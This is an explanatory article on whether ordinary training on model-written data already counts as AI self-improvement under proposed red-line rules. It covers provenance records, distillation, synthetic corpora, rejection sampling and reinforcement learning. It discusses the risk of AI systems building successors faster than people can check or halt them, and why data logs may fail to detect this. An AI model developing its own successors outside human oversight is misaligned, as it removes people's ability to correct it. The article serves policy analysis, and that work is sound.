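# Whether routine training on AI-generated data already counts as AI self-improvement

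## The rule, the record and the objection

AI self-improvement is the use of AI systems to make AI systems better, including later versions of themselves. Decades ago, the mathematician I. J. Good called its extreme form an "intelligence explosion", in which each improvement makes the next one easier. Parts of it are now routine, since developers train new models on text and grades produced by earlier models. Scientists and campaigners have called for a prohibition on AI that builds its own successors without enough human input. The dispute is over whether such a prohibition would already cover ordinary training and, if so, what it should measure instead.

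### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. Making one takes four steps, which overlap in practice.

In pretraining, the first stage, the developer gathers an enormous body of text, code and images, removes duplicates and harmful material, and has a neural network predict each piece of text from what precedes it. Every wrong prediction leads to a small change in the network's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. Pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. The result is a base model, which can continue a text but makes a poor assistant.

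Post-training turns the base model into something people can use. In supervised fine-tuning, the developer continues training the model on a smaller set of worked examples. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can come from human ratings, a verifier or a judge. A verifier is a check that does not rely on a model's opinion, such as a proof checker or a suite of software tests. A judge is a model that scores outputs and can be wrong.

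Developers then evaluate the model's ability and safety, and they usually alternate between post-training and evaluation until the results meet their specification.

Finally, researchers decide what to train next. They study the model's failures, choose a data mixture, an architecture, a training method and a computing budget, and start another run. An earlier model can help with any of the four steps. It can write pretraining text, supply or score the attempts in post-training, draft the test questions, or propose the next experiment.

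### What the rule prohibits and what the record logs

A loop-closure rule prohibits AI development once AI systems produce or improve their successors without sufficient human input. A successor is a later model whose training an earlier model has influenced, including a further-trained version of the same model. Such rules address the worry that people could lose control of AI. If models build better models faster than people can examine them, people may no longer be able to correct the new models. Scientific American reported that Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, thinks self-improvement could increase this risk.

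Sources differ on how much human input is "sufficient". A declaration by Nobel laureates, described in the Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races*, seeks to prevent "fully-automated recursive self-improvement" where nobody can monitor and halt it. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system "fully autonomously designing and developing its own successor". In Axios' *Anthropic warns AI could soon help build its own successors* (2026), the company's co-founder Jack Clark speaks of new versions of Claude coming about "without human involvement", while Scientific American paraphrases the same idea as development "with little human input". If two people at a laboratory sign off on work that AI agents planned and carried out, the laboratory is developing successors with little human input, but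 the process is not fully automated. Longer proposals, including *A Narrow Path* and a draft international agreement from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), try to settle such questions with exemptions, approved methods or counts of computing power.

Whatever the threshold is, someone has to check whether it has been crossed. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, an open letter launched at the United Nations General Assembly in September 2025, asks governments for prohibitions that are "clear and verifiable". The FAQ on its website suggests an international verification body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. A provenance record is an obvious candidate for what such a body would inspect.

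A provenance record is a log of where each item of training data came from, including which model produced it, if any. An entry might note that model 3 wrote a solution to a programming problem, that the solution passed a test suite, and that it was then used in the post-training of model 4. Such records are appealing because software can tag each item when it is created, and counting the tags doesn't require judging how much a researcher's contribution mattered. If an inspector could add up the entries and compare the AI-written share with a legal limit, that numerical limit could replace the vague phrase "sufficient human input", much as nuclear inspectors audit uranium stocks by weight.

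All this assumes that AI's share of control over the successor rises with its share of the training data. This is doubtful, because "the loop is closed" can describe three quite different situations.

### Three meanings of a closed loop

In the data sense, the loop is closed when an AI's outputs enter its successor's training data. For example, a model writes a million practice problems and the next model trains on them. The loop is still closed if people chose the topics, checked a sample and discarded half the problems, because the rest are in the training data.

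In the judgement sense, AI judgements decide what the successor learns, regardless of who wrote the material. If an AI judge picks the better of two answers and training pushes the successor towards that answer, the judge's preferences shape the successor even when people wrote both answers.

In the direction sense of self-improvement, AI systems choose the research problem, design the experiment, interpret the outcome and approve the new model. This is the sense Anthropic and the laureates mean.

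*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) sorts 1,250 papers from 2024 to 2026 along two axes. The first is what improves, which can be a system's behaviour once in use, its weights through training, the evaluator that defines "better", or the research process itself. The second is the degree of loop closure, which depends on who validates an improvement. With a human in the loop, a person reviews each change. With a human on the loop, the signal for improvement is automatic, but people audit the outcomes and control deployment. In a closed loop, the system generates, validates and applies its own improvements without human review.

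Under this scheme, a training run full of AI-written data can still have a human on the loop, as most published work does. Chen and colleagues find that nearly all the papers study bounded self-refinement, meaning improvement against a fixed external standard, with people auditing the results. They distinguish this from open-ended self-improvement, in which the system also changes the standard or the mechanism of improvement. Closed loops are rare in every category. Their finding describes the literature better than the industry, though. A single annotator classified a sample of papers, largely by keyword rules, and Chen and colleagues concede that they can see practice inside the leading laboratories only through what those laboratories publish.

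The scheme classifies a loop by who validates the improvement and doesn't separately record who chose the direction, a gap that matters for any rule. If agents selected every experiment for a year and a person then audited the outcome and controlled the release, the loop would still count as one with a human on it. The direction sense of closure combines two separate jobs, directing research and approving its result. In current practice, both are also somewhat separate from the hands-on work. Chen and colleagues cite Anthropic's report that Claude wrote over 80% of the company's merged code as of May 2026, along with its admission that choosing which problems matter remained the bottleneck.

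### The objection in premises

Critics of loop-closure rules start from the data and judgement senses and argue roughly as follows.

1. A loop-closure rule turns on how far AI systems contribute to their successors.
2. Ordinary development already includes such contributions.
3. A provenance record shows an AI contribution both in ordinary development and in the development that the rule is meant to stop.
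4. Therefore the record alone cannot separate the two.

The conclusion is only that an inspector cannot apply a loop-closure rule using provenance records alone. Such rules may still be a good idea, and the records may still be worth keeping. But drafters must either count every AI contribution, which would forbid what developers do all the time, or add a test for which contributions count.

Someone could reject the first premise and base the rule on the absence of people instead of the presence of AI. That would be closer to the intended meaning of most of the quoted wordings. But it would do little to make the record more useful, because a log of where data came from doesn't include what the researchers decided.

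The second premise is a factual claim and the hardest of the three to deny. Chen and colleagues describe bounded self-refinement as "already industrial practice". The amount of human or external input that remains varies a good deal from one practice to the next.

The third premise is the weakest part of the argument. Two logs can both record an AI contribution but differ in its size or kind, so an inspector might still be able to tell them apart. The conclusion follows only if no pattern in the log is a reliable sign of the development the rule is meant to stop. One way to establish this is to find cases that look harmless in the log but aren't, or that look harmful but aren't.

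### The Red Lines exchange

A short version of the objection appeared on the discussion forum LessWrong, in the comments on the September 2025 post *Global Call for AI Red Lines Signed by Nobel Laureates*. One commenter asked whether the most important red line wouldn't be one against strong superintelligence, meaning AI agents as far beyond people as people are beyond animals. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, a lead organiser of the call and executive director of the French Center for AI Safety, which initiated it, replied that one also wants a line on the precursors of such a system, "and this is why we have a red line on self-improvement".

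The next commenter asked what that might look like in practice, and pointed out that AI laboratories already use AI for writing code, help with hardware design, evaluations and RLAIF (reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which a model's judgements replace some or all human preference ratings). The commenter added that even distillation, which trains a student model to reproduce a teacher model's outputs, and training itself "could sort of be thought of as a kind of self-improvement". This list is broader than the premises above require. AI-written code and chip designs support the second premise but not the third, because they would not appear in a log of training data.

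The writer then suggested ways to fix the line. It could cover only fully autonomous self-improvement, but having a human rubber-stamp AI decisions might barely slow an intelligence explosion. It could instead depend on a measure of how autonomous a laboratory's research is, with the limit at "only somewhat autonomous", though the writer doubted that even a robust threshold would prevent superintelligence rather than delay it. The last suggestion was to leave research methods unrestricted and base the line on a benchmark of long real-world tasks, such as running a small business. The thread continued without an answer.

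Segerie defended thresholds in general when he replied to a different critic. He argued that aviation and nuclear power work with a fixed acceptable chance of catastrophe per year, and that it hardly matters that the figure could have been ten times higher or lower. This is a fair reply to the complaint that any cut-off for autonomy would be arbitrary. But it does not answer the commenter's objection, which is about knowing what to measure before setting a threshold, as aviation regulators already do.

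The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* asks governments to agree on red lines by the end of 2026, but it doesn't specify any, including on self-improvement. The FAQ gives examples and warns that the campaign endorses none in particular. One example, under the heading of autonomous self-replication, would prohibit AI systems "capable of replicating or significantly improving themselves without explicit human authorization". So "we have a red line" somewhat overstates the position. The organisers have updated the FAQ since the launch (it now cites a report from March 2026), so the wording in September 2025 may have been different. They credit the example to a consensus of Chinese and American scientists. This is most likely the *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), which has an entry headed "Autonomous Replication or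 Improvement".

Segerie said the call left out specifics because exact wording is "pretty finicky", the core team was itself unsure, and he thought some versions were worse than none. He later proposed a candidate from OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. Its "Critical" level for self-improvement means fully automated AI research and development. The two signs it lists are an agent that outperforms human research scientists and a full generation of model improvement in a fifth of the time that equivalent progress took in 2024, sustained for several months.

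Neither wording fits the objection's first premise well. The FAQ example concerns what a system can do and whether a person authorised it, so routine distillation, which a company's own staff order and supervise, seems to fall outside it. OpenAI's threshold measures automation and speed. A provenance record doesn't directly show capability, authorisation, automation or speed. The objection is therefore stronger against the plan to enforce a loop-closure rule through data records than against the lines that Segerie and his colleagues suggested.

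### Four test cases

Four invented cases make it possible to check a proposed test against something definite.

- Case A: a human team distils a smaller model from its predecessor.
- Case B: a human team trains a successor on its own checked attempts, graded partly by an AI judge.
- Case C: AI agents choose the data recipe and run the experiments, and a person approves the final run.
- Case D: AI agents design the architecture and the training method and launch the run, using only human-written text.

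| Case | AI outputs in the training data | AI judgements decide what the successor learns | Who directs and who approves |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | No separate judge | People do both |
| B | Yes | In part | People do both |
| C | As the agents choose | Yes, through the recipe | Agents direct, a person approves |
| D | No | No judge grades the text | Agents do both |

Cases A and B represent ordinary development. Real counterparts to case C have begun to appear on a modest scale. The *MNN-Pocket-0.3B Technical Report* (2026) describes a fine-tuning loop for a small language model in which one agent categorizes the model's failures, another sets quotas for new training examples, and a third writes the examples, while a main agent coordinates the work and decides on model versions. *Cura 1T* (2026), on a healthcare model, describes a similar cycle of planning, training, evaluation and refinement,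 but a person approves the plan and inspects the candidate before the next round, which is more supervision than case C allows. *CARE* (2026), on a system for customer-service agents, describes automatic error attribution and training, with evaluation and deployment gates that a new version must pass before it reaches customers. All three papers describe the work as recursive self-improvement, although people retain some control over release in at least two of the projects.

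Case D has no such counterpart. It comes closest to what Anthropic means by recursive self-improvement, and the company wrote in June 2026 that "we are not there yet".

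## Training on model-written text: synthetic corpora and distillation

Case A, in which a team distils a smaller model from its predecessor, is one of many ways to train on a model's output. Such output is called synthetic data, which Lambert defines in *Lecture 7* of his post-training course as any training data that comes at least in part from another AI model. He calls this definition very broad. It covers both a model's Hindi translation of an English article, where a person supplied the facts and their order, and a model's long solution to a problem it posed itself. Most synthetic text comes from four practices.

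| Practice | What goes in | What the model adds | What people choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing documents | Human-written documents | New wording, format or language | The documents, the prompt, the rewriting model, the filter |
| Writing documents from seeds | A topic, a fact or a sample question | Most of the content | The seeds, the instructions, the quality checks |
| Writing instructions and answers | Example tasks or source texts | The requests and the responses | The range of tasks, the style of answer |
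| Copying reasoning traces | Problems | The working and usually the answer | The problems, the teacher, which traces to keep |

Developers count the results in tokens, the words and fragments of words that a model reads and writes.

### Rephrasing human documents

*Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) describes the simplest version, in which a model is prompted to rewrite a real web page as an English Wikipedia article. The originals average 1,243 tokens and the rewrites average 708. Because word choice is partly random, the model can produce many different rewrites of one page. The training data combines these rewrites with the originals.

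A faithful rewrite contains no new facts, but it still helps, apparently because models learn poorly from plain repetition. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) compared repetition with rephrasing and reformatting in models of up to 2 billion parameters, which had only a tenth of the text that would normally suit their size. Rewriting was worth 3.4 to 5.2 times as many tokens as repeating the originals. The two larger models outperformed models that had a correspondingly larger supply of fresh text. Whenever the progress of the model being trained stalled, an update redirected the rewriting models towards material it had not yet absorbed, so an automatic process decided which human content to emphasise.

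Translation works in much the same way. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) describes how NVIDIA, the chipmaker that develops the open Nemotron models, used Google's Gemma 4 to translate English documents into twelve Indian languages. Gemma then scored each translation against its source from 0 to 100. NVIDIA kept translations that scored at least 75, and Gemma rewrote and rechecked the rest. People reviewed a sample to improve the prompts and checks. NVIDIA acknowledges that a model may favour its own translations.

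Ten more languages brought the collection to about 2.83 trillion tokens. But NVIDIA made it for a training stage that allotted only 10 billion tokens to this collection and natural Indian-language text combined, so a developer can generate hundreds of times more text than it trains on. Scores on five Indian-language tests rose by 5 to 10 percentage points, though the experiment doesn't show how much of that came from the synthetic text.

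People still make many decisions here. *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (2026) tested three of them (the prompt, the rewriting model and the source text) by training a new model on 21 billion tokens for each combination. It then used the best combination to produce a dataset of 486 billion tokens. The rewriting model does not need to be very capable. *It's All Training* (2026), from the AI company PleIAs, cites an earlier finding that returns diminish once the rewriting model has more than about 3 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards.

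### Writing new documents from seeds

When a model writes from a seed, it supplies more of the content itself. For one dataset in *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA extracted 91 programming concepts from HumanEval, a standard test of Python skills. GPT-OSS-20B, a small open model from OpenAI, wrote about 14 million problems that combined up to four concepts each. The larger GPT-OSS-120B wrote solutions, producing about 23 million problem-solution pairs. NVIDIA then discarded solutions that loaded unrequested libraries or weren't valid Python, leaving 15 million. These checks show that the code is valid Python, but not that it solves the problem. Because the concepts came from HumanEval, a higher HumanEval score would also be weak evidence of better programming in general.

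Models can generate useful training data from almost no seed text. For another dataset, NVIDIA used prompts as short as "Write a function". The models produced many near-duplicates, and the final set had only 0.2 billion tokens. Adding it at the end of a smaller model's pretraining still raised scores on three coding tests by one or two points. People contributed little to these problems beyond deciding which to discard.

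PleIAs, by contrast, controlled the seeds closely. Its researchers chose 58,698 Wikipedia articles, mostly from a list of vital topics that Wikipedia's editors maintain. They used a frontier model's outputs to train two small models, one to write questions about a passage and one to write answers with reasoning. They also set the probabilities for six properties of each question, including its type, difficulty and language. They made a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a hedge, because a model that sees only confident answers learns to answer everything confidently. The researchers therefore decided which facts the student would learn and in what proportions, even though people wrote almost none of the resulting 80 billion tokens.

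Microsoft applied this approach to Phi-4, a widely used 14-billion-parameter model released in December 2024. According to the *Phi-4 Technical Report*, synthetic data made up 40% of the model's pretraining tokens, and rewritten web text made up another 15%.

### Instructions, answers and reasoning traces

Models took over writing instructions and answers earlier than they did pretraining text. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* of June 2024 states that over 98% of its post-training data was synthetic. The company used about 20,000 human-annotated examples, half for fine-tuning and half for training a reward model, which scores answers. That reward model then helped select the synthetic examples, so the human ratings influenced training far more than their share of the data suggests.

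Developers now use such data in pretraining as well as post-training. *Nemotron 3 Super* lists instruction-style text among its pretraining sources. *EngGPT2* (2026), a report on an openly released model, describes an NVIDIA dataset of this kind. The dataset began with high-quality mathematics and science questions, and Qwen3 and DeepSeek models expanded them over several rounds into harder multiple-choice questions with worked solutions. Anyone who distributes a model trained on this dataset must follow the licence terms of Qwen and DeepSeek, so some developers already have a legal reason to track which models wrote their data.

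A reasoning trace is the step-by-step working that a model produces before its answer. *DeepSeek-R1* (January 2025) made training on another model's traces a standard technique. DeepSeek fine-tuned six smaller Qwen and Llama models on about 800,000 examples, roughly three-quarters of them reasoning problems. The 32-billion-parameter model solved 72.6% of the problems in AIME 2024, an American mathematics competition, compared with 47.0% for a model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning. An intermediate version of R1 wrote the reasoning examples, and DeepSeek then went back to its original base model and trained it on the same 800,000 examples as a step toward the final R1.

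Traces also explain much of the growth in instruction data. Lambert compares three well-known public datasets. Stanford Alpaca (2023) had 52,000 prompts and about 10 million tokens, or roughly 200 tokens per prompt. Tülu 3 (2024) had about 500 tokens per prompt. OpenThoughts 3 (2025) had 1.2 million prompts and about 10 billion tokens, or more than 8,000 tokens per prompt. Models wrote nearly all of the added text. The benefit of traces depends on the task. When PleIAs retrained a 600-million-parameter model without them, its multiple-choice accuracy barely changed, but its accuracy on open-ended questions fell from 24.3% to 22.0%.

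### Copying probabilities instead of words

In all these practices the student learns from finished text. In its original, technical sense, distillation uses the teacher's probabilities. At every position in a text, a language model assigns a probability to each token that could come next. Training then reduces a loss, a number that measures how far the student's probabilities are from the teacher's, summed over the positions *t* in the text:

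loss = Σₜ KL(teacherₜ || studentₜ), where KL(p || q) = Σₖ p(k) · ln(p(k) / q(k))

Here *k* runs over the possible next tokens. KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities agree and positive otherwise.

Suppose that only three tokens are possible at some position. The teacher gives them probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the student gives them 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The loss at this position is

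0.7 ln(0.7/0.5) + 0.2 ln(0.2/0.3) + 0.1 ln(0.1/0.2) ≈ 0.2355 − 0.0811 − 0.0693 ≈ 0.085 nats

(A nat is the unit of information used with natural logarithms.) Training reduces this number by raising the student's probability for the first token and lowering it for the other two.

A student trained on the teacher's written text sees only one token at this position. Seven times out of ten it is the first token, and the loss is −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. Two times out of ten it is the second token, and training then raises the probability of a token that the student already rates too highly. These errors cancel out over many samples. The average loss is about 0.887, of which 0.802 comes from the teacher's own randomness and can't be removed by training. The remaining 0.085 is the same divergence as before. Training on text therefore moves the student towards the same distribution as training on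 the teacher's probabilities, but with more noise. Lambert derives this equivalence in general. It no longer holds if a developer keeps only the teacher's correct answers, because the student then learns to imitate only a selected part of the teacher's output.

The two methods also require different access to the teacher model. Anyone who can buy a model's answers can train on them. To copy the teacher's probabilities, a developer normally needs its weights and a student that divides text into the same tokens. Lambert notes that the technique is therefore widely used within a lab's own family of models.

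To make Nemotron 3.5 Lightning, for example, NVIDIA took an existing small model and distilled it for a trillion tokens from a teacher, the next larger model in the family, using the teacher's 128 most likely tokens at each position. The loss gave a weight of 0.9 to divergence from the teacher and 0.1 to ordinary next-token prediction. The text came from a pretraining mixture that NVIDIA already had, much of it human-written. A log of who wrote each document would therefore show a good deal of human text, even though the main training signal came from a model.

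In on-policy distillation, the student writes the text instead of the teacher. It attempts a task, and the teacher supplies its probabilities for every token the student chose. A student trained only on the teacher's flawless work never learns to recover from its own mistakes, and on a long task one mistake tends to lead to another. In its model card for Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA (2026) says it uses the method because the training text more closely matches the student's real behaviour. The usual loss is KL(student || teacher), with the order reversed because the samples now come from the student. In the three-token example it would be about 0.092 nats.

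Nemotron 3 Ultra learned from more than ten teacher models, each a specialist in some domain. Lambert points out that this suits large organisations, because separate groups can each train a specialist and merge the results later.

In on-policy self-distillation, the same model is both student and teacher, but the teacher has extra information. Lambert's example is Composer 2.5, a coding model from Cursor. A judge checks the model's attempts against a list of common bugs and inserts a hint wherever it finds one. The hint changes the probabilities the model assigns to what comes next, and training moves the model's predictions without the hint towards these new probabilities. Eventually the model should avoid the bug unaided. This method is particularly useful to frontier developers, because they have no stronger model to learn from. Everything the student gains must come from the hint or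 from abilities the model already had but didn't reliably use.

### How common model-written text is

Open-weight developers, who publish their models' weights, provide the best evidence. They often state how much synthetic text they generated or used, but rarely in a way that gives a single figure for its share of the training data.

*Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest documented uses of synthetic training data, for a model with 400 billion parameters. The data company DatologyAI generated over 8 trillion tokens for it, including about 6.5 trillion of rephrased web text, 1 trillion in languages other than English and 0.8 trillion of code. The full mixture had 20 trillion tokens, and the model trained on a proportional sample of 17 trillion. If every generated token entered the mixture once, the synthetic share would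 be about 40%, but the report doesn't confirm that.

NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra, which has 550 billion parameters, on 20 trillion tokens. According to *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), web text made up about 49% of the first 15 trillion tokens and 38% of the rest, or about 46% overall. This web text includes both filtered human-written pages and synthetic versions of them, but NVIDIA doesn't give the split. Other categories also contain synthetic text. The model card describes the fine-tuning data as synthetic across code, mathematics, science and general knowledge.

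*A Sovereign, Open-Source Foundation Model for German and English* (2026) gives a finer breakdown. NVIDIA's specialised and instruction-style collections, which are mainly synthetic text, account for 2.92 trillion training tokens, or 12.7% of the total. Five sets of synthetic code add about 3.5%, so the synthetic share is probably at least 16%. The 2.92 trillion figure includes repeats, because the developers used NVIDIA's collections three to six times over. The collections contain only about 0.6 trillion distinct tokens.

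*It's All Training* lists MiniMax, Kimi and NVIDIA among the developers whose recent major models rely on rephrasing. The published figures leave out unlabelled synthetic text. Nemotron 3 Ultra's data, for instance, includes 173 billion new tokens of code collected from GitHub up to September 2025, by which time many programmers were using AI tools.

Closed laboratories disclose much less. Anthropic's May 2025 system card for Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4, a safety document, lists internally generated data alongside public web text, third-party data, contractors' work and data from consenting users. OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5 mentions public internet data, data from partners, and material that users, human trainers and researchers provide or generate. Neither document states how many tokens were used, what share was synthetic, which models, if any, generated text, or whether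 a larger unreleased model served as a teacher.

The PleIAs researchers write that many frontier laboratories have built internal datasets from the outputs of state-of-the-art models, and Lambert believes that leading models now need synthetic data to reach the frontier. Both are well placed to know, but they are judging the closed laboratories from outside. The open developers' percentages may not apply to those laboratories either, because a company with more money for human experts might use less synthetic text, and one with a better unreleased model might use more. Still, the objection's second premise is only that the practice is ordinary, and among open-weight developers it plainly is.

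### Where human data still does better

Experiments that replace all human text give mixed results. *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (2025) trained about 600 models, the largest with 3 billion parameters, on natural web text, synthetic text and mixtures of the two. Models trained only on rephrased text learned no faster than those trained on natural text, and models trained only on synthetic textbooks did worse. But a mixture of one-third rephrased and two-thirds natural text did much better than natural text alone.

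PleIAs seems to contradict this. Its fully synthetic 600-million-parameter model beat two models trained on human documents with the same amount of computing by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice tests. Much of the disagreement probably arises because the first project measured how well models predict text, whereas PleIAs measured how well they answer questions, and its synthetic data consists largely of questions and answers. The two comparison models received only brief training in answering questions. PleIAs argues that the gap is too large for format alone to explain, which may be right, but longer training would have made the test fairer.

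Human text has a clearer advantage in breadth. The PleIAs models lag well behind on tests of broad web knowledge, which the researchers attribute to their limited set of seeds. Microsoft ran into a similar problem with its Phi series. The early Phi-1.5 learned mostly from synthetic textbooks, and later versions brought back curated web pages. The Phi-4 report found that models trained only on synthetic data did worse on knowledge-heavy tests and invented more facts. A model can explain a seed in many ways, but it can't supply an event or obscure fact that neither it nor the seed contains.

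People also remain important for defining good answers. Lambert thinks synthetic data has "largely won" for instructions, but he says frontier laboratories still treat human preference data as a competitive advantage and benchmarks still need human grounding. In his account, people start the progress and synthetic data then scales it up. Models can lose variety when they train repeatedly on their own output, a problem called model collapse, but Lambert considers this worry outdated provided that developers filter the data and mix in human text.

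### Whether this closes a loop

In the data sense, all of these practices form a loop in which models generate text that trains later models, sometimes across several companies. *Nemotron 3 Super* lists models from Alibaba, DeepSeek and OpenAI as sources of its training text, which makes NVIDIA's model a successor to all of them. Anthropic's definition would not cover this, because it requires a system to develop its own successor.

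Distillation also makes data and judgement hard to separate. Case A has no separate judge, yet the teacher's probabilities set the target for every token, which gives the teacher much finer control than a judge has when it picks the better of two answers. People still provided the direction, since NVIDIA's researchers chose Lightning's teacher, its trillion tokens, the loss and the learning schedule. If case A is harmless, it is because people made these choices and the result is a smaller model that roughly matches an existing one.

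Distilling a stronger teacher into a smaller student normally spreads capability without advancing the frontier. The DeepSeek students were much better than other models of their size but weaker than R1. A student can overtake its teacher, though. Microsoft reported that Phi-4 outscored GPT-4o, the source of much of its synthetic data, on science and math tests. The newer Nemotron 3.5 Super, distilled from the base version of Nemotron 3 Ultra, scored 51.78% on SWE-bench Pro, a software engineering test, and surpassed the finished Ultra with about 4.6 times fewer active parameters. NVIDIA also trained it on code repositories and with reinforcement learning after the distillation, so distillation alone doesn't explain the result. Neither teacher was the strongest model available, so overtaking them did not advance the frontier.

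The opposite direction, in which a predecessor writes data for a stronger successor, matters more for a rule against self-improvement. Nemotron 3 Ultra appears to be a clear example, since much smaller Qwen3 models wrote part of its training text, but NVIDIA didn't measure how this text affected Ultra. It tested the legal data on the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3 Nano, whose average score on a legal benchmark rose from 64.6 to 74.7. That data came mainly from a Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters, so the gain may be ordinary transfer from a large model to a small one.

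A test of factual recall was more telling. Nano trained on text that a Qwen3 model of about the same size had written using facts from Wikipedia, and its accuracy on a multiple-choice version of SimpleQA rose from about 40% to 50%. Together with the finding that small rewriters are nearly as good as large ones, this suggests that a predecessor can help an equal or stronger successor mainly by presenting human knowledge in a form that is easier to learn. That could extend the frontier, as better textbooks could produce better students, but it still draws on what people have written.

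Self-distillation depends less on human-written text. In Composer's case, the new information came from a judge with a list of common bugs. Engineers who compile such a list are still telling the model what to fix, but that human contribution disappears if a model compiles the list from its own failures, even though the training examples could be identical.

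## Training on checked attempts: rejection sampling, reinforcement learning and self-play

A model can also learn from its own attempts at a task, without a teacher or example solutions. The developer only needs a way to tell good attempts from bad ones. In mathematics and programming this is usually a verifier, which can be as simple as an answer key. Case B, in which a human team trains a successor on its own checked attempts, works this way, as does much of the training behind current reasoning models.

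### Keeping the attempts that pass

Rejection sampling is the simplest method.

1. The model generates several attempts at each problem, with enough randomness that the attempts differ.
2. A verifier compares each final answer with the known one, or runs each program against tests.
3. The developer keeps the attempts that pass and discards the rest.
4. Fine-tuning on the kept attempts makes the model more likely to produce similar ones.
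5. The updated model attempts the problems again, and the cycle repeats.

STaR (2022) applied rejection sampling to step-by-step reasoning by keeping the explanations that ended in a correct answer. ReST-EM (2023) scaled the method up, and Chen and colleagues describe STaR's recipe as still the backbone of this kind of training. People have to supply the problems and answers, but not the reasoning, which is the most expensive part of a worked example. The method's weakness is that the verifier checks only the final answer. A model that guesses on four-option questions will pass about a quarter of the time, and the bad reasoning behind those correct guesses then enters the training data.

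The method also depends on the model sometimes succeeding. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *n* independent attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 16 attempts | At least one success in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 97% | Almost certain |
| 1% | 15% | 92% |
| 0% | Never | Never |

More sampling can therefore turn up rare successes, at a price. It does nothing for a problem the model never solves.

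### How much information the checker supplies

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measured the gap between student and teacher in distillation, also measures how far the filter shifts the model's output. Let m(y) be the probability that the model produces attempt *y*. Once the failures are gone, each passing attempt has probability m(y)/p, because the passing attempts together made up a share *p* of the original output. Summed over the passing attempts, and with logarithms to base 2 so that the result is in bits, the divergence is

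Σ (m(y)/p) · log₂((m(y)/p) / m(y)) = log₂(1/p) = −log₂(p)

If 20% of a model's attempts succeed, keeping only those gives a distribution whose KL divergence from the model's original one is log₂ 5, or about 2.3 bits. The divergence is 1 bit at a success rate of 50% and about 6.6 bits at 1%. Fine-tuning moves the model towards the filtered distribution, though in practice only part of the way.

This information comes from the checker. If the developer kept a random fifth of the attempts instead of the fifth that passed, the training set would contain just as much AI-written text, but its distribution would match what the model already produces. The divergence would then be zero, and the model would have nothing to learn except noise. The formula doesn't measure whether the checker's verdicts are right. A faulty checker that passed the wrong fifth would also shift the model by 2.3 bits, but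 toward worse answers.

### Reinforcement learning on the model's own rollouts

Rejection sampling discards failed attempts, whereas reinforcement learning can also use them. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), as defined in *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025), the developer needs only tasks and their correct answers. The model writes its own reasoning, and a verifier scores only the final answer. Each scored attempt is called a rollout.

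A common algorithm, GRPO (group relative policy optimization), makes a group of rollouts for each problem and compares them with one another:

advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose two of ten rollouts pass and score 1, while the rest score 0. The average is 0.2 and the standard deviation is 0.4, so each passing rollout has an advantage of 2 and each failing one has −0.5. The update makes the tokens of the passing rollouts more likely and those of the failing rollouts less likely.

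If all ten attempts fail, every score equals the average, so every advantage is zero. Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, point out that the hardest problems, which the model could learn the most from, therefore contribute nothing to training. At a success rate of 1%, about 85% of groups of 16 attempts would contain no successes.

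One remedy is a checker that gives partial credit. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) compared a pass-or-fail score with a count of how many required proof steps the verifier accepted. Using the count raised the share of verified programs from 71.0% to 93.5% on code generation, but made little difference on repairing annotations (75.2% against 76.7%). In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation* (2026), scoring programs by the share of tests they passed sped up early learning, but the model ended up solving nearly the same problems as with a pass-or-fail score. Partial credit for tests may have helped less than partial credit for proof steps because a program can pass some tests for the wrong reasons.

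The objection to loop-closure rules is strongest here. A developer who trains on synthetic documents could, in principle, go back to human ones. Reinforcement learning has no such alternative, because it works by changing the probabilities of things the model itself did. If a problem takes 100 tokens to state and the model makes 16 attempts of 5,000 tokens each, training adjusts the probabilities of 80,000 tokens, all of them AI output. The outside contribution is the problem, the answer key and 16 verdicts, which together carry at most 16 bits. A rule against training on AI outputs would forbid the method, however closely people supervised it. Drafters who wanted to allow it would have to exempt it or put it on a list of approved methods, like the one in MIRI's draft agreement.

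Training on finished solutions can be a poor substitute. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* also tested fine-tuning on the benchmark's own reference proofs, and the model did worse on both tasks than it had before any of this training. The paper's explanation is that finished proofs don't show a model how to recover from a failing attempt, which is similar to the case for on-policy distillation.

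### Self-play, from board games to self-written problems

In ordinary RLVR, people still choose the problems. Self-play can remove this input too, because the model supplies its own opponents or tasks. The classic example is AlphaZero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned chess, shogi and Go by playing against itself. It started from random weights, studied no human games and became stronger than any human player. The rules of each game already determine who wins, so they served as a perfect verifier.

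Language has no such rules, and early self-play with language models relied on human examples. SPIN (2024) trained a model against its own previous version, but Chen and colleagues note that the method provably converges to the distribution of its training data. Later systems write their own problems.

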